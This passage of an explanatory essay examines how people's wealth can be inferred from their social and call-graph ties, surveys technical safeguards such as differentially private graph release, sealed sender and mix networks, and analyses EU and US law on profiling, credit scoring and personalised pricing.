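An older way to protect a published graph is to alter it until each person resembles at least k − 1 others. In the simplest version, each person must have the same number of contacts, or degree, as at least k − 1 others. Our graph of twelve people passes this test for k = 2, since two people have four contacts, two have three, two have two and six have one. Yet someone who knows a little about Ana's contacts can still identify her, as in the coded records.

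A stricter version gives each person a double with exactly the same position. We can do this by removing the ties between Ben and Finn and between Carla and Hugo, and adding ties between Kim and Finn, Leo and Hugo, and Kim and Leo. The graph then has two matching halves.

| Person | CI before | CI after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 10 |
| Jon | 2 | 10 |
| Ben and Carla | 15 | 8 |
| Kim and Leo | 0 | 8 |
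| Dan and Iris | 3 | 3 |

Someone looking for Ana now has to choose between two identical nodes. But we made five changes to a graph of only twelve ties, and the altered copy would mislead anyone studying who is well connected. Kim and Leo, who had the lowest possible scores, now score the same as Ben and Carla, who had the highest.

Giving people identical positions in the graph isn't enough to prevent an analyst from inferring their wealth. Before we changed the graph, Ben and Carla had the same position, and both had a CI of 15. An analyst who thinks that people with a high CI are probably wealthy can guess that both of them are wealthy without being able to tell them apart.

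A publisher can also replace ties at random. Suppose there are two income groups of equal size, and each of a person's 25 contacts has a 60 percent chance of being in the same group as that person. Replacing half of all ties with ties to random people lowers that chance to 55 percent and the accuracy of a majority vote from 85 to 69 percent. But if the publisher keeps everyone's number of contacts the same, degree remains fully visible, and much of CI would too, since it closely follows degree. This kind of rewiring would therefore protect more against guesses based on contacts' incomes than against guesses based on position.

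### Differentially private copies of a graph

Some newer methods publish an artificial graph that resembles the original and has a differential privacy guarantee. In the survey and benchmark *SoK*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) tested eight methods with tie-level protection on four social networks of about 4,000 to 58,000 people. They varied ε from 0.5 to 20.

Most methods kept people in roughly the same order by PageRank, and one reproduced the order almost perfectly at moderate and high values of ε. But with most methods, the communities that an algorithm found in the copy matched the original ones only about as well as random groups would. An analyst could therefore still see who was central, but couldn't rely on the diversity ratio, which depends on communities. The benchmark didn't include CI, and PageRank alone predicted wealth poorly in Mexico, so these results don't establish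 how well someone could infer wealth from the copies.

The copies also revealed some of the ties they were meant to hide. On the Facebook network, a standard method for predicting ties was right about 60 percent of the time. Another attack, designed to rebuild the original graph, typically cut the error from about 140 percent in the published copy to 79 percent. Neither result changed much between ε = 1 and ε = 9. D'Silva and colleagues suspect that the copies leak ties because all the methods assume ties are independent. In real networks, one tie between two groups makes others more likely, so the remaining ties give clues about the missing ones.

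Person-level protection reduced usefulness far more. One method connected far too many people to each other. Another has to delete people at random, and D'Silva and colleagues calculated that it would delete nearly everyone in a network of 200 people even at ε = 100, which gives hardly any protection. PrivDPR performed best. It trains a neural network to approximate people's PageRank and then draws new ties to match.

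The same team later found that PrivDPR's published code gives less privacy than claimed. In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026), they ran the code on pairs of graphs that differed only in one person's ties. In one pair, the first graph had a hub with ties to 999 people, two of whom also had a tie to each other. The second graph had only the tie between those two. Under PrivDPR's claimed person-level protection at ε = 0.1, any result should have been at most about 1.1 times as likely for one graph as for the other, apart from a tiny allowed probability of failure. The number of ties in the output was enough to show that the code broke this limit.

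The code failed on all six pairs whose results the team presented, including two based on real social networks, each time at 99 percent confidence. One failure disproves the guarantee for this code. The audit covered only one method, so it doesn't show how common such failures are, but it is a reason to test the software before accepting a published value of ε.

### Taipan

An attacker can train a model on one graph and use it to infer sensitive traits that a publisher has removed from another. Song and Palanisamy's attack, Taipan, works this way. The training graph, called an auxiliary graph, must include some people whose traits are known, and could come from a source such as a public archive or a data leak. The target graph still contains ties and harmless traits.

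Taipan first trains a graph neural network on the auxiliary graph to infer several traits at once, sharing parts of the model between traits that tend to be correlated. It then runs the model on the target graph, keeps the most confident predictions and treats them as known. Finally, it adjusts a small part of the model to fit both graphs. The attacker never needs to query the publisher's systems.

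Song and Palanisamy tested it on four graphs. Two came from Pokec, a Slovak social network, where the ties are friendships and the traits were age, gender and region. The other two, German and Credit, connect bank clients with similar accounts or payment habits, so they don't show who knows whom. The traits for both were age and marital status, and the German graph also included gender. PrivDPR produced the protected versions, with ε between 0.1 and 10.

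| Target graph | Average AUC, unprotected | Average AUC, protected |
|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 0.77–0.80 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Pokec-n | 0.71–0.77 | 0.66 |
| German | 0.67–0.73 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Credit | 0.60–0.66 | 0.50–0.51 |

The attack lost little accuracy on Pokec-z, but on Credit it was no better than guessing. The F1 score of about 80 percent that Song and Palanisamy cite as evidence of a substantial leak on the protected Credit graph is misleading, because a method can get a high F1 by favouring the most common answer. On the unprotected Credit graph, random guesses based on how common each answer was had an F1 of 72 percent and an AUC of 0.50.

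The Pokec results don't show that the ties revealed people's sensitive traits, either, because the attack also used the non-sensitive traits in users' profiles, which PrivDPR left untouched. Pokec-z has 277 traits per person, so much of the information may have come from the profiles. Song and Palanisamy didn't test the ties alone. Their protected graphs may also have been less protected than the stated ε implies, given what the audit found in PrivDPR's code.

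The unprotected figures in the table come from the easiest setting, in which the auxiliary and target graphs are two halves of the same dataset. When Song and Palanisamy trained the model on one Slovak province and used it on the other, the average AUC was 0.64 to 0.66. It was only 0.51 to 0.54 when they trained it on Credit and used it on German. They also restricted their work to graphs with homophily and didn't try to infer income. Taipan shows that a guarantee that protects ties can leave traits exposed when profiles come with the graph, but it provides little evidence on whether wealth can be inferred from contacts alone.

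### Private contact discovery

A service can avoid learning the ties instead of adding noise to them. Private contact discovery lets an app find which numbers in a user's address book belong to other users without showing the operator the whole address book. The encrypted messaging app Signal does the matching inside a secure enclave. Another technique, private set intersection, uses cryptography to find the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest.

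Either approach can keep the operator from learning the ties in address books, including ties to people who never joined. That would prevent OpenAI's stored codes from being used to reveal a non-user's contacts. Both approaches require extra computing or data. An enclave has to search its list of users without revealing which entries it reads. Some versions of private set intersection send each phone a compressed list of all users, which would take about 4 gigabytes for a billion users at four bytes each.

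Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from the kind of Intel enclave that Signal has used. Private matching also doesn't stop someone from submitting an invented address book. In 2021, Christoph Hagen and colleagues reported checking every US mobile number against Signal and a tenth of them against WhatsApp. Such checks reveal who uses a service but not whom they know. The larger gap is that private matching protects only contact discovery, and an operator that delivers people's messages can learn many of the same ties once they start talking.

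### Sealed sender

Signal's sealed sender feature, introduced in 2018, works like a letter without a return address. The app puts the sender's name inside the encrypted message, so the server has the delivery address but not the sender's identity. This takes little computing power, but it makes abuse harder to control because the server can't block a sender it can't identify. To limit abuse, Signal requires a token that people normally share only with their contacts.

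Each message still reveals its source network address and arrival time to the server. In 2021, Ian Martiny and colleagues showed that timing alone could link two people after as few as five messages. When Ben's phone receives a message from Ana, it automatically sends her a receipt. The server can't identify either sender, but it can detect a delivery to Ben followed moments later by one to Ana.

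Suppose that 1 percent of a million users receive something in the few seconds after any delivery to Ben. After one message, about 10,000 strangers are candidates along with Ana. After five messages, the chance that any stranger has appeared every time is about 1 in 10,000. An operator would have to keep and analyse delivery times to do this, so sealed sender still protects people whose operator keeps no such records.

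### Mix networks

A mix network, which David Chaum proposed in 1981, hides the link between sender and recipient by passing messages through several relays. Ana's phone wraps her message in layers of encryption, one for each relay. Each relay waits for a batch of messages, removes one layer from each, shuffles them and sends them on. The message's origin is visible only to the first relay, and its destination only to the last. If at least one relay is honest, the others can't simply match the messages that went in to those that came out.

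This can hide the link between Ana and Ben from both the messaging operator and someone watching the network, as long as they don't also identify themselves to the operator when they log in. It delays messages, which have to wait for others to hide among. The network can shorten the wait by adding dummy messages, but these use up data and battery. Debajyoti Das and colleagues proved in 2018 that no such system can combine strong anonymity with both low delay and little dummy traffic. Tor is faster because it forwards data without waiting to shuffle it, but someone who can watch both ends can match the timing. Dangol found the same trade-off in tests of agent traffic.

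Even a good mix network leaks information about regular contacts over time. Each time Ben receives a message, an observer can list everyone who sent something shortly before and rule out those who were silent. This takes longer than with sealed sender because batches are larger and delays vary. To prevent it completely, everyone would have to send the same amount of traffic all the time, even when they had nothing to say.

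### Short retention

An operator that needs to know the ties only briefly can delete them afterward. If it deletes delivery records after 30 days, thieves and anyone who later demands the data can get at most a month of contacts. The AT&T records stolen in 2024 dated from 2022, so a one-year limit applied to every copy would have erased them before the theft. Deletion does hinder work that needs a long history, such as resolving billing disputes or detecting fraud.

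A month of records still reveals a good deal. If Ana calls Ben about once a week at random times, a 30-day record has a 99 percent chance of including the tie. If she calls Dan about once every two months, the chance is 39 percent. Short retention therefore removes mostly weak ties, which may matter more for wealth if Granovetter was right about acquaintances and job opportunities. But the operator can calculate a score every month and keep the scores, so an effective limit has to cover scores, embeddings and backups as well as the original records. Deletion also can't recall copies that have already left the company, and the Dutch study found that a six-year-old graph could be as useful for predicting income as a two-year-old one.

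### Graphs that stay on the device

A phone can store its owner's contacts and call history locally and use them to suggest whom to call or to sort messages, without sending the data to the operator or its business partners. Like the messages on a single phone, Ana's own contacts wouldn't be enough to calculate her CI. Her phone also couldn't suggest friends of friends. Users without a backup may lose the data if they lose the phone, but a backup that the company can read would remove the privacy benefit.

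Keeping data on a device doesn't prevent a company from using it to infer sensitive traits. The company could send every phone a model that estimates wealth from the number and variety of its owner's contacts, and collect only the estimate while the ties stay on the phone. Keeping the graph on the device also doesn't address delivery records.

### What each party can still see

The table compares these safeguards with the earlier ones, considering each separately. "Buyer" here means anyone who gets data from the operator.

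| Safeguard | Operator | Buyer | Outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting content | Sees all ties it delivers | Sees any ties it receives | Sees traffic patterns |
| Codes instead of names | Sees names and ties | Sees positions, and may re-identify people | Same as buyer if the data are public |
| Tie-level noise on published degrees | Sees the original graph | Sees roughly how many contacts people have | Same as buyer |
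| Randomly flipping every possible tie on devices | Sees group patterns only, unless it delivers the messages | Sees group patterns only | Sees group patterns, and any network traffic |
| Person-level protection for a model | Can use the model on raw ties | Can use the model on any ties it has | Can use a published model on any ties it collects |
| Making people look alike | Sees the original graph | Can't single people out easily, but sees shared positions | Same as buyer |
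| Private contact discovery | Can't see address books, but sees messages it delivers | Gets no ties from address books | Sees traffic patterns |
| Sealed sender | Sees recipients, and may work out senders from timing | Gets few direct records of ties | Sees traffic patterns |
| Mix network | Sees little, apart from long-term patterns | Gets few or no ties | Sees little, apart from long-term patterns |
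| Short retention | Sees recent ties and any scores it keeps | Gets recent ties, but may have older copies | Can keep its own record of traffic |
| Graph kept on the device | Sees what phones report and messages it delivers | Gets only what the operator has | Sees traffic patterns |

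## What the law says about an inferred economic status

A phone company has to know who is calling whom to connect the calls, so no technical safeguard can fully hide its customers' ties from it. The law can still limit what the company does with them. But most privacy rules were written for data that people hand over, and a company that guesses Ana's wealth has produced that data itself.

### Profiling in Europe

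The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Article 4 defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as predicting their "economic situation". The definition applies whatever kind of personal data a company starts from. Estimating Ana's income from her three ties is therefore profiling, even if she has never used the service and the ties come from her friends' address books.

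The company needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's interests don't override. It generally has to tell people about the profiling and give them their data on request. If someone objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, along with genetic data and biometric data used for identification. A company can't process these without an exception such as explicit consent. Income, wealth and debt aren't on the list.

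The EU's Court of Justice has extended Article 9 to some inferences. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published some of the details online. The declarations named spouses and partners, and a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from those names. The court held that publishing the names counted as processing sensitive data, even though no declaration mentioned orientation.

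The ruling doesn't help with a guess about wealth, because wealth isn't a protected category however a company learns it. But it could matter for the graph coordinates, because those that predicted Dutch incomes also predicted who identified as Turkish. A company that builds them to estimate income may therefore also be processing data about ethnic origin. The court hasn't decided whether Article 9 covers a probability inferred from a pattern of ties, which is less direct than the fairly direct deduction a partner's name allows. But in a case involving Meta (C-252/21, 2023), it said that Article 9 can apply whether or not the information revealed is correct.

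### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. After a lender relied on a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to refuse someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. In C-634/21 (2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

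A score based on someone's ties could fall under the same rule. A platform that sells wealth scores has to meet the conditions of Article 22 if lenders largely follow the scores, but probably doesn't if a loan officer treats them as one minor factor among many.

People also have a right to an explanation. In C-203/22 (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the assessment had used her data. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

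When a score comes from a graph, such an explanation can reveal data about someone else. Suppose Ana asks about her CI of 14 and the company tells her it would be 4 without Ben. If she knows the formula, she can work out how many contacts Ben has. Her score is 2 × 7, so her three contacts contribute 7 in total. Without Ben, it would be 1 × 4, so the other two contribute 4. Ben therefore contributes 3, which means he has four contacts. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, C-203/22 requires it to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

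### Coded records and the Digital Omnibus

An analyst who receives only the coded record of customer K7 may be outside the GDPR. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU banking authority had sent a consulting firm comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court of Justice held that whether such data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The authority could identify the commenters, so it still had to tell them who would receive their comments.

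The phone company likewise remains responsible for K7's record, and the GDPR covers the offer it sends to Ana. Whether the GDPR covers the analyst is less certain, because a person's pattern of contacts can identify them. The law may not apply to someone who has only the coded graph until they obtain other call records to match against it.

The European Commission tried to settle this in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the package's new definition of personal data would have made clear that data isn't necessarily personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, rejected that change in the negotiating position it announced on October 21, 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr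 KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council wants to keep the current definition and add rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance from the European Data Protection Board.

None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl expected it to do so in February 2027. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Parliament may therefore agree its position later than Rudl expected.

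### Call records and the AI Act

Europe's strictest rule on ties is in the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which is older than the GDPR and covers traffic data, including the record of who called whom. Article 6 requires a communications provider to erase or anonymise this data when it is no longer needed to deliver a message or settle a bill. With consent, the provider may use the data to market communications services or provide extra ones. A scheme like the Mexican credit card trial would therefore be hard to run in the EU without asking customers first. Ben's consent alone may not be enough, because a call involves two people and Article 5 requires the consent of "the users concerned" for most monitoring of communications.

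Since 2020, the directive has also covered messaging apps such as WhatsApp, but it doesn't cover every tie on an AI platform. Following an account doesn't send a message to a chosen recipient, and European telecoms law excludes messaging that is only a minor feature tied to another service. Group chats inside an AI assistant may or may not count as such a feature.

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. Social scoring means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, including inferred ones, and then treating them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. The ban applies to companies as well as governments. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of an insurer that uses unrelated spending data to set life insurance prices. Charging people more because of who they know looks similar, but no court has ruled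 on it.

The Act also classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it must meet requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Until then, a credit score based on someone's contacts is subject to the GDPR and consumer credit law, but not to these requirements.

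### The United States

The United States has no general privacy law at federal level, so the answer depends on the state, the industry and the use.

California comes closest to the European approach. Its Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are entitled to the inferences a business has generated internally, though not to the algorithm behind them. The right to deletion is narrower because it covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so a business can argue that it may keep its own inferences.

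California also has a list of sensitive information, which people can tell a business to stop using for most purposes beyond the service they asked for. The list includes the contents of their emails and texts, but not their income or the record of whom they wrote to.

The state's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, give people a right to opt out or get an explanation. They cover only decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and health care, and they expressly exclude advertising. A separate rule requires a risk assessment when an employer uses automated systems to infer traits such as workers' economic situation from systematic observation. That rule could apply to a workplace assistant that maps employees' contacts.

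Whether federal credit law covers an inferred wealth score depends on who uses it. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that supplies information for decisions about credit, insurance or employment is a consumer reporting agency, and must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, let people see their files and investigate disputes. A platform that sold wealth scores to lenders would probably qualify, even if it computed them from ties alone, but one that used them only for its own advertising wouldn't. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other traits, but not by wealth.

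The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A secret wealth score is deceptive if the company has misled people about it. If the company hasn't, the FTC has to show that the practice is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. People can't avoid a score they don't know about, but it is harder to prove that a guess alone injures them.

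Section 222 of the Communications Act sets a stricter rule for phone companies, which need a customer's approval for most uses of calling records beyond providing the service. It doesn't cover AI platforms or most messaging apps. The Stored Communications Act even allows providers of electronic communications to share records with anyone except the government, as long as the records don't include the content of communications.

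### Police access to ties

The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, and courts have treated a person's ties as less private than their location. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a phone company record the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from home, which in effect gave them part of his ego network without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a search, because he had voluntarily given the numbers to the company.

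In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to records of a phone's location, which it considered far more revealing than phone numbers and bank records. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained Google location data for 19 users near a credit union, at first without names, and eventually identified three of them. The court ruled that acquiring the suspect's data was a search even though the data covered only about two hours. It did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

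*Chatrie* doesn't overrule *Smith*, so a bare list of calls probably still gets little constitutional protection. But some of its reasoning could apply to ties. The court's official summary quotes an earlier opinion that even brief monitoring can expose a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations", and an interaction graph records associations directly. The summary also rejects the idea that people give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. A defence lawyer could argue that analysing a whole country's ties reveals much more than the numbers one man dialled in 1976. Prosecutors would reply that *Carpenter* treated phone numbers as different.

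None of this restricts a platform's own guesses, because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government.

### One platform under both systems

Suppose an AI platform has 10 million users who can follow each other and join group chats. It calculates everyone's CI and treats the top tenth as wealthy. These users see advertisements for private banking and pay $24 a month for a subscription that costs everyone else $20.

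If the score works as well as it did in our phone company example, about 650,000 of the million people who pay extra wouldn't be wealthy. The platform would collect about $31 million a year from people it had misjudged.

| What the platform does | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates the score | Needs a legal ground, and perhaps consent for group-chat records | Needs no general permission, but Californians can ask to see the score |
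| Chooses advertisements | Must stop if the user objects | California's automated-decision rules don't apply |
| Sets prices | Must disclose that the price is personalised | Depends on state and local law |
| Sells the score to lenders | Article 22 applies if lenders rely on it heavily | Federal credit reporting law probably applies |

In the EU, the platform would struggle to justify the advertisements without consent. In the case against Meta, the court found that users of a free social network can't reasonably expect it to personalise advertising with their data unless they agree. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans platforms from targeting advertisements with the sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, but that list doesn't include wealth.

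The law is less clear about the price. Under European regulators' guidelines on Article 22, personalised prices can have a significant effect if they are high enough to shut someone out of a service. Four dollars a month probably isn't high enough to do that. The social scoring ban might apply instead, because the platform uses people's friendships to decide what they pay. The platform could reply that charging more to people it believes are rich isn't the kind of harm the ban was meant to prevent, but that argument is weaker for the 650,000 of them who aren't rich.

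California's new rules don't cover decisions about subscriptions to AI services, so they wouldn't let users opt out of the price. New York State requires sellers to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price, and the bill that New York City's council passed in November 2026 would ban such pricing. The FTC could argue that small overcharges add up to a substantial injury when a million people pay them. The platform would answer that the scheme keeps the price lower for everyone else.

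### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more general remedy in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that European law protects the data people provide much better than the conclusions companies draw from it. For example, the Court of Justice had held in a case about residence permits that a person's right of access didn't cover the legal analysis in their file.

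Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, which companies use for important decisions even though they are hard to verify and invade privacy or damage someone's reputation. Before using one, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose, and that the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

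A lender that wanted to use CI would probably struggle with all three. Applicants' calls have no obvious bearing on whether they will repay a loan, and the published evidence for CI comes mostly from group averages. The test is less clear for Togo's emergency payments, where the phone model made many mistakes but fewer than the alternatives. Reliability has to be judged against something, and the proposal leaves that standard to regulators and courts.

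Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argue in *Opinions can be incorrect (in our opinion)!* that the GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to opinions about people, which would give people grounds to challenge a badly founded guess about them. The SCHUFA and Austrian rulings have since strengthened people's rights over credit scores, but not over wealth scores that never lead to a significant decision.

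The right is also limited because it belongs to one person and the guess depends on many people's data. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), Alicia Solow-Niederman argues that giving people control over their own data can't protect them from inferences drawn from other people's. A reliability test might also encourage companies to collect more ties and income labels to make their guesses more accurate. Greater accuracy wouldn't answer Mühlhoff's objection, which applies to correct predictions too.

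In the United States, the proposal could also conflict with free speech law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A company might argue that its conclusions about customers deserve similar protection.

### Finding an inference that nobody sees

All these rights are hard to use if the platform never shows anyone the score. Ana sees a price of 24 dollars and has no reason to think it depends on who her friends are.

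She can ask the platform for her data. Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights as workers. But a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposals would weaken employees' data protection rights. A May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) would let companies refuse a request if they could show that the person had an abusive intention. Even a full reply may not help much, because she may not recognize a column called "segment 7" as an estimate of her wealth.

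Researchers can test a platform from outside by comparing the prices it offers to different accounts. If it showed the higher price to 50 percent of well-connected accounts and 40 percent of others, a tester would need nearly 400 accounts of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Well-connected test accounts are hard to create because CI depends on the contacts of an account's contacts. Each one needs a network of convincing accounts around it, and the platform may remove them as bots. Volunteers with real accounts would avoid that problem, but they differ in many ways besides their ties.

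Under Article 58 of the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand information from a company and get access to its data and equipment. The FTC can order companies to report on their practices without first accusing them of anything, and in 2024 it used this power to question eight companies about personalised pricing. An inspector could look for income data joined to the graph, models that take degree or CI as an input, and code that passes those models' output to the pricing system.

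The inspector could also test a score whose purpose is unclear. Suppose 2,000 volunteers share their tax records, 500 of them are wealthy, and the regulator asks the platform for all their scores. If the scores were unrelated to wealth, the AUC would fall between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95 percent of the time. An AUC of 0.60, as in our phone company example, would be strong evidence that the score is correlated with wealth.

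Evidence that a system treats people differently by wealth wouldn't prove that anyone intended it to. In the Mexican trial, the team sent credit card offers to people according to their collective influence (CI), without estimating anybody's wealth at that stage. A platform could also train a model to predict who will accept a higher price and never use the word "income". In Europe this would still be profiling, because the definition includes predicting people's behaviour and preferences. But a law that banned only the inference of economic status might not cover this, so regulators would also need rules about how companies use their scores, whatever the scores are called.
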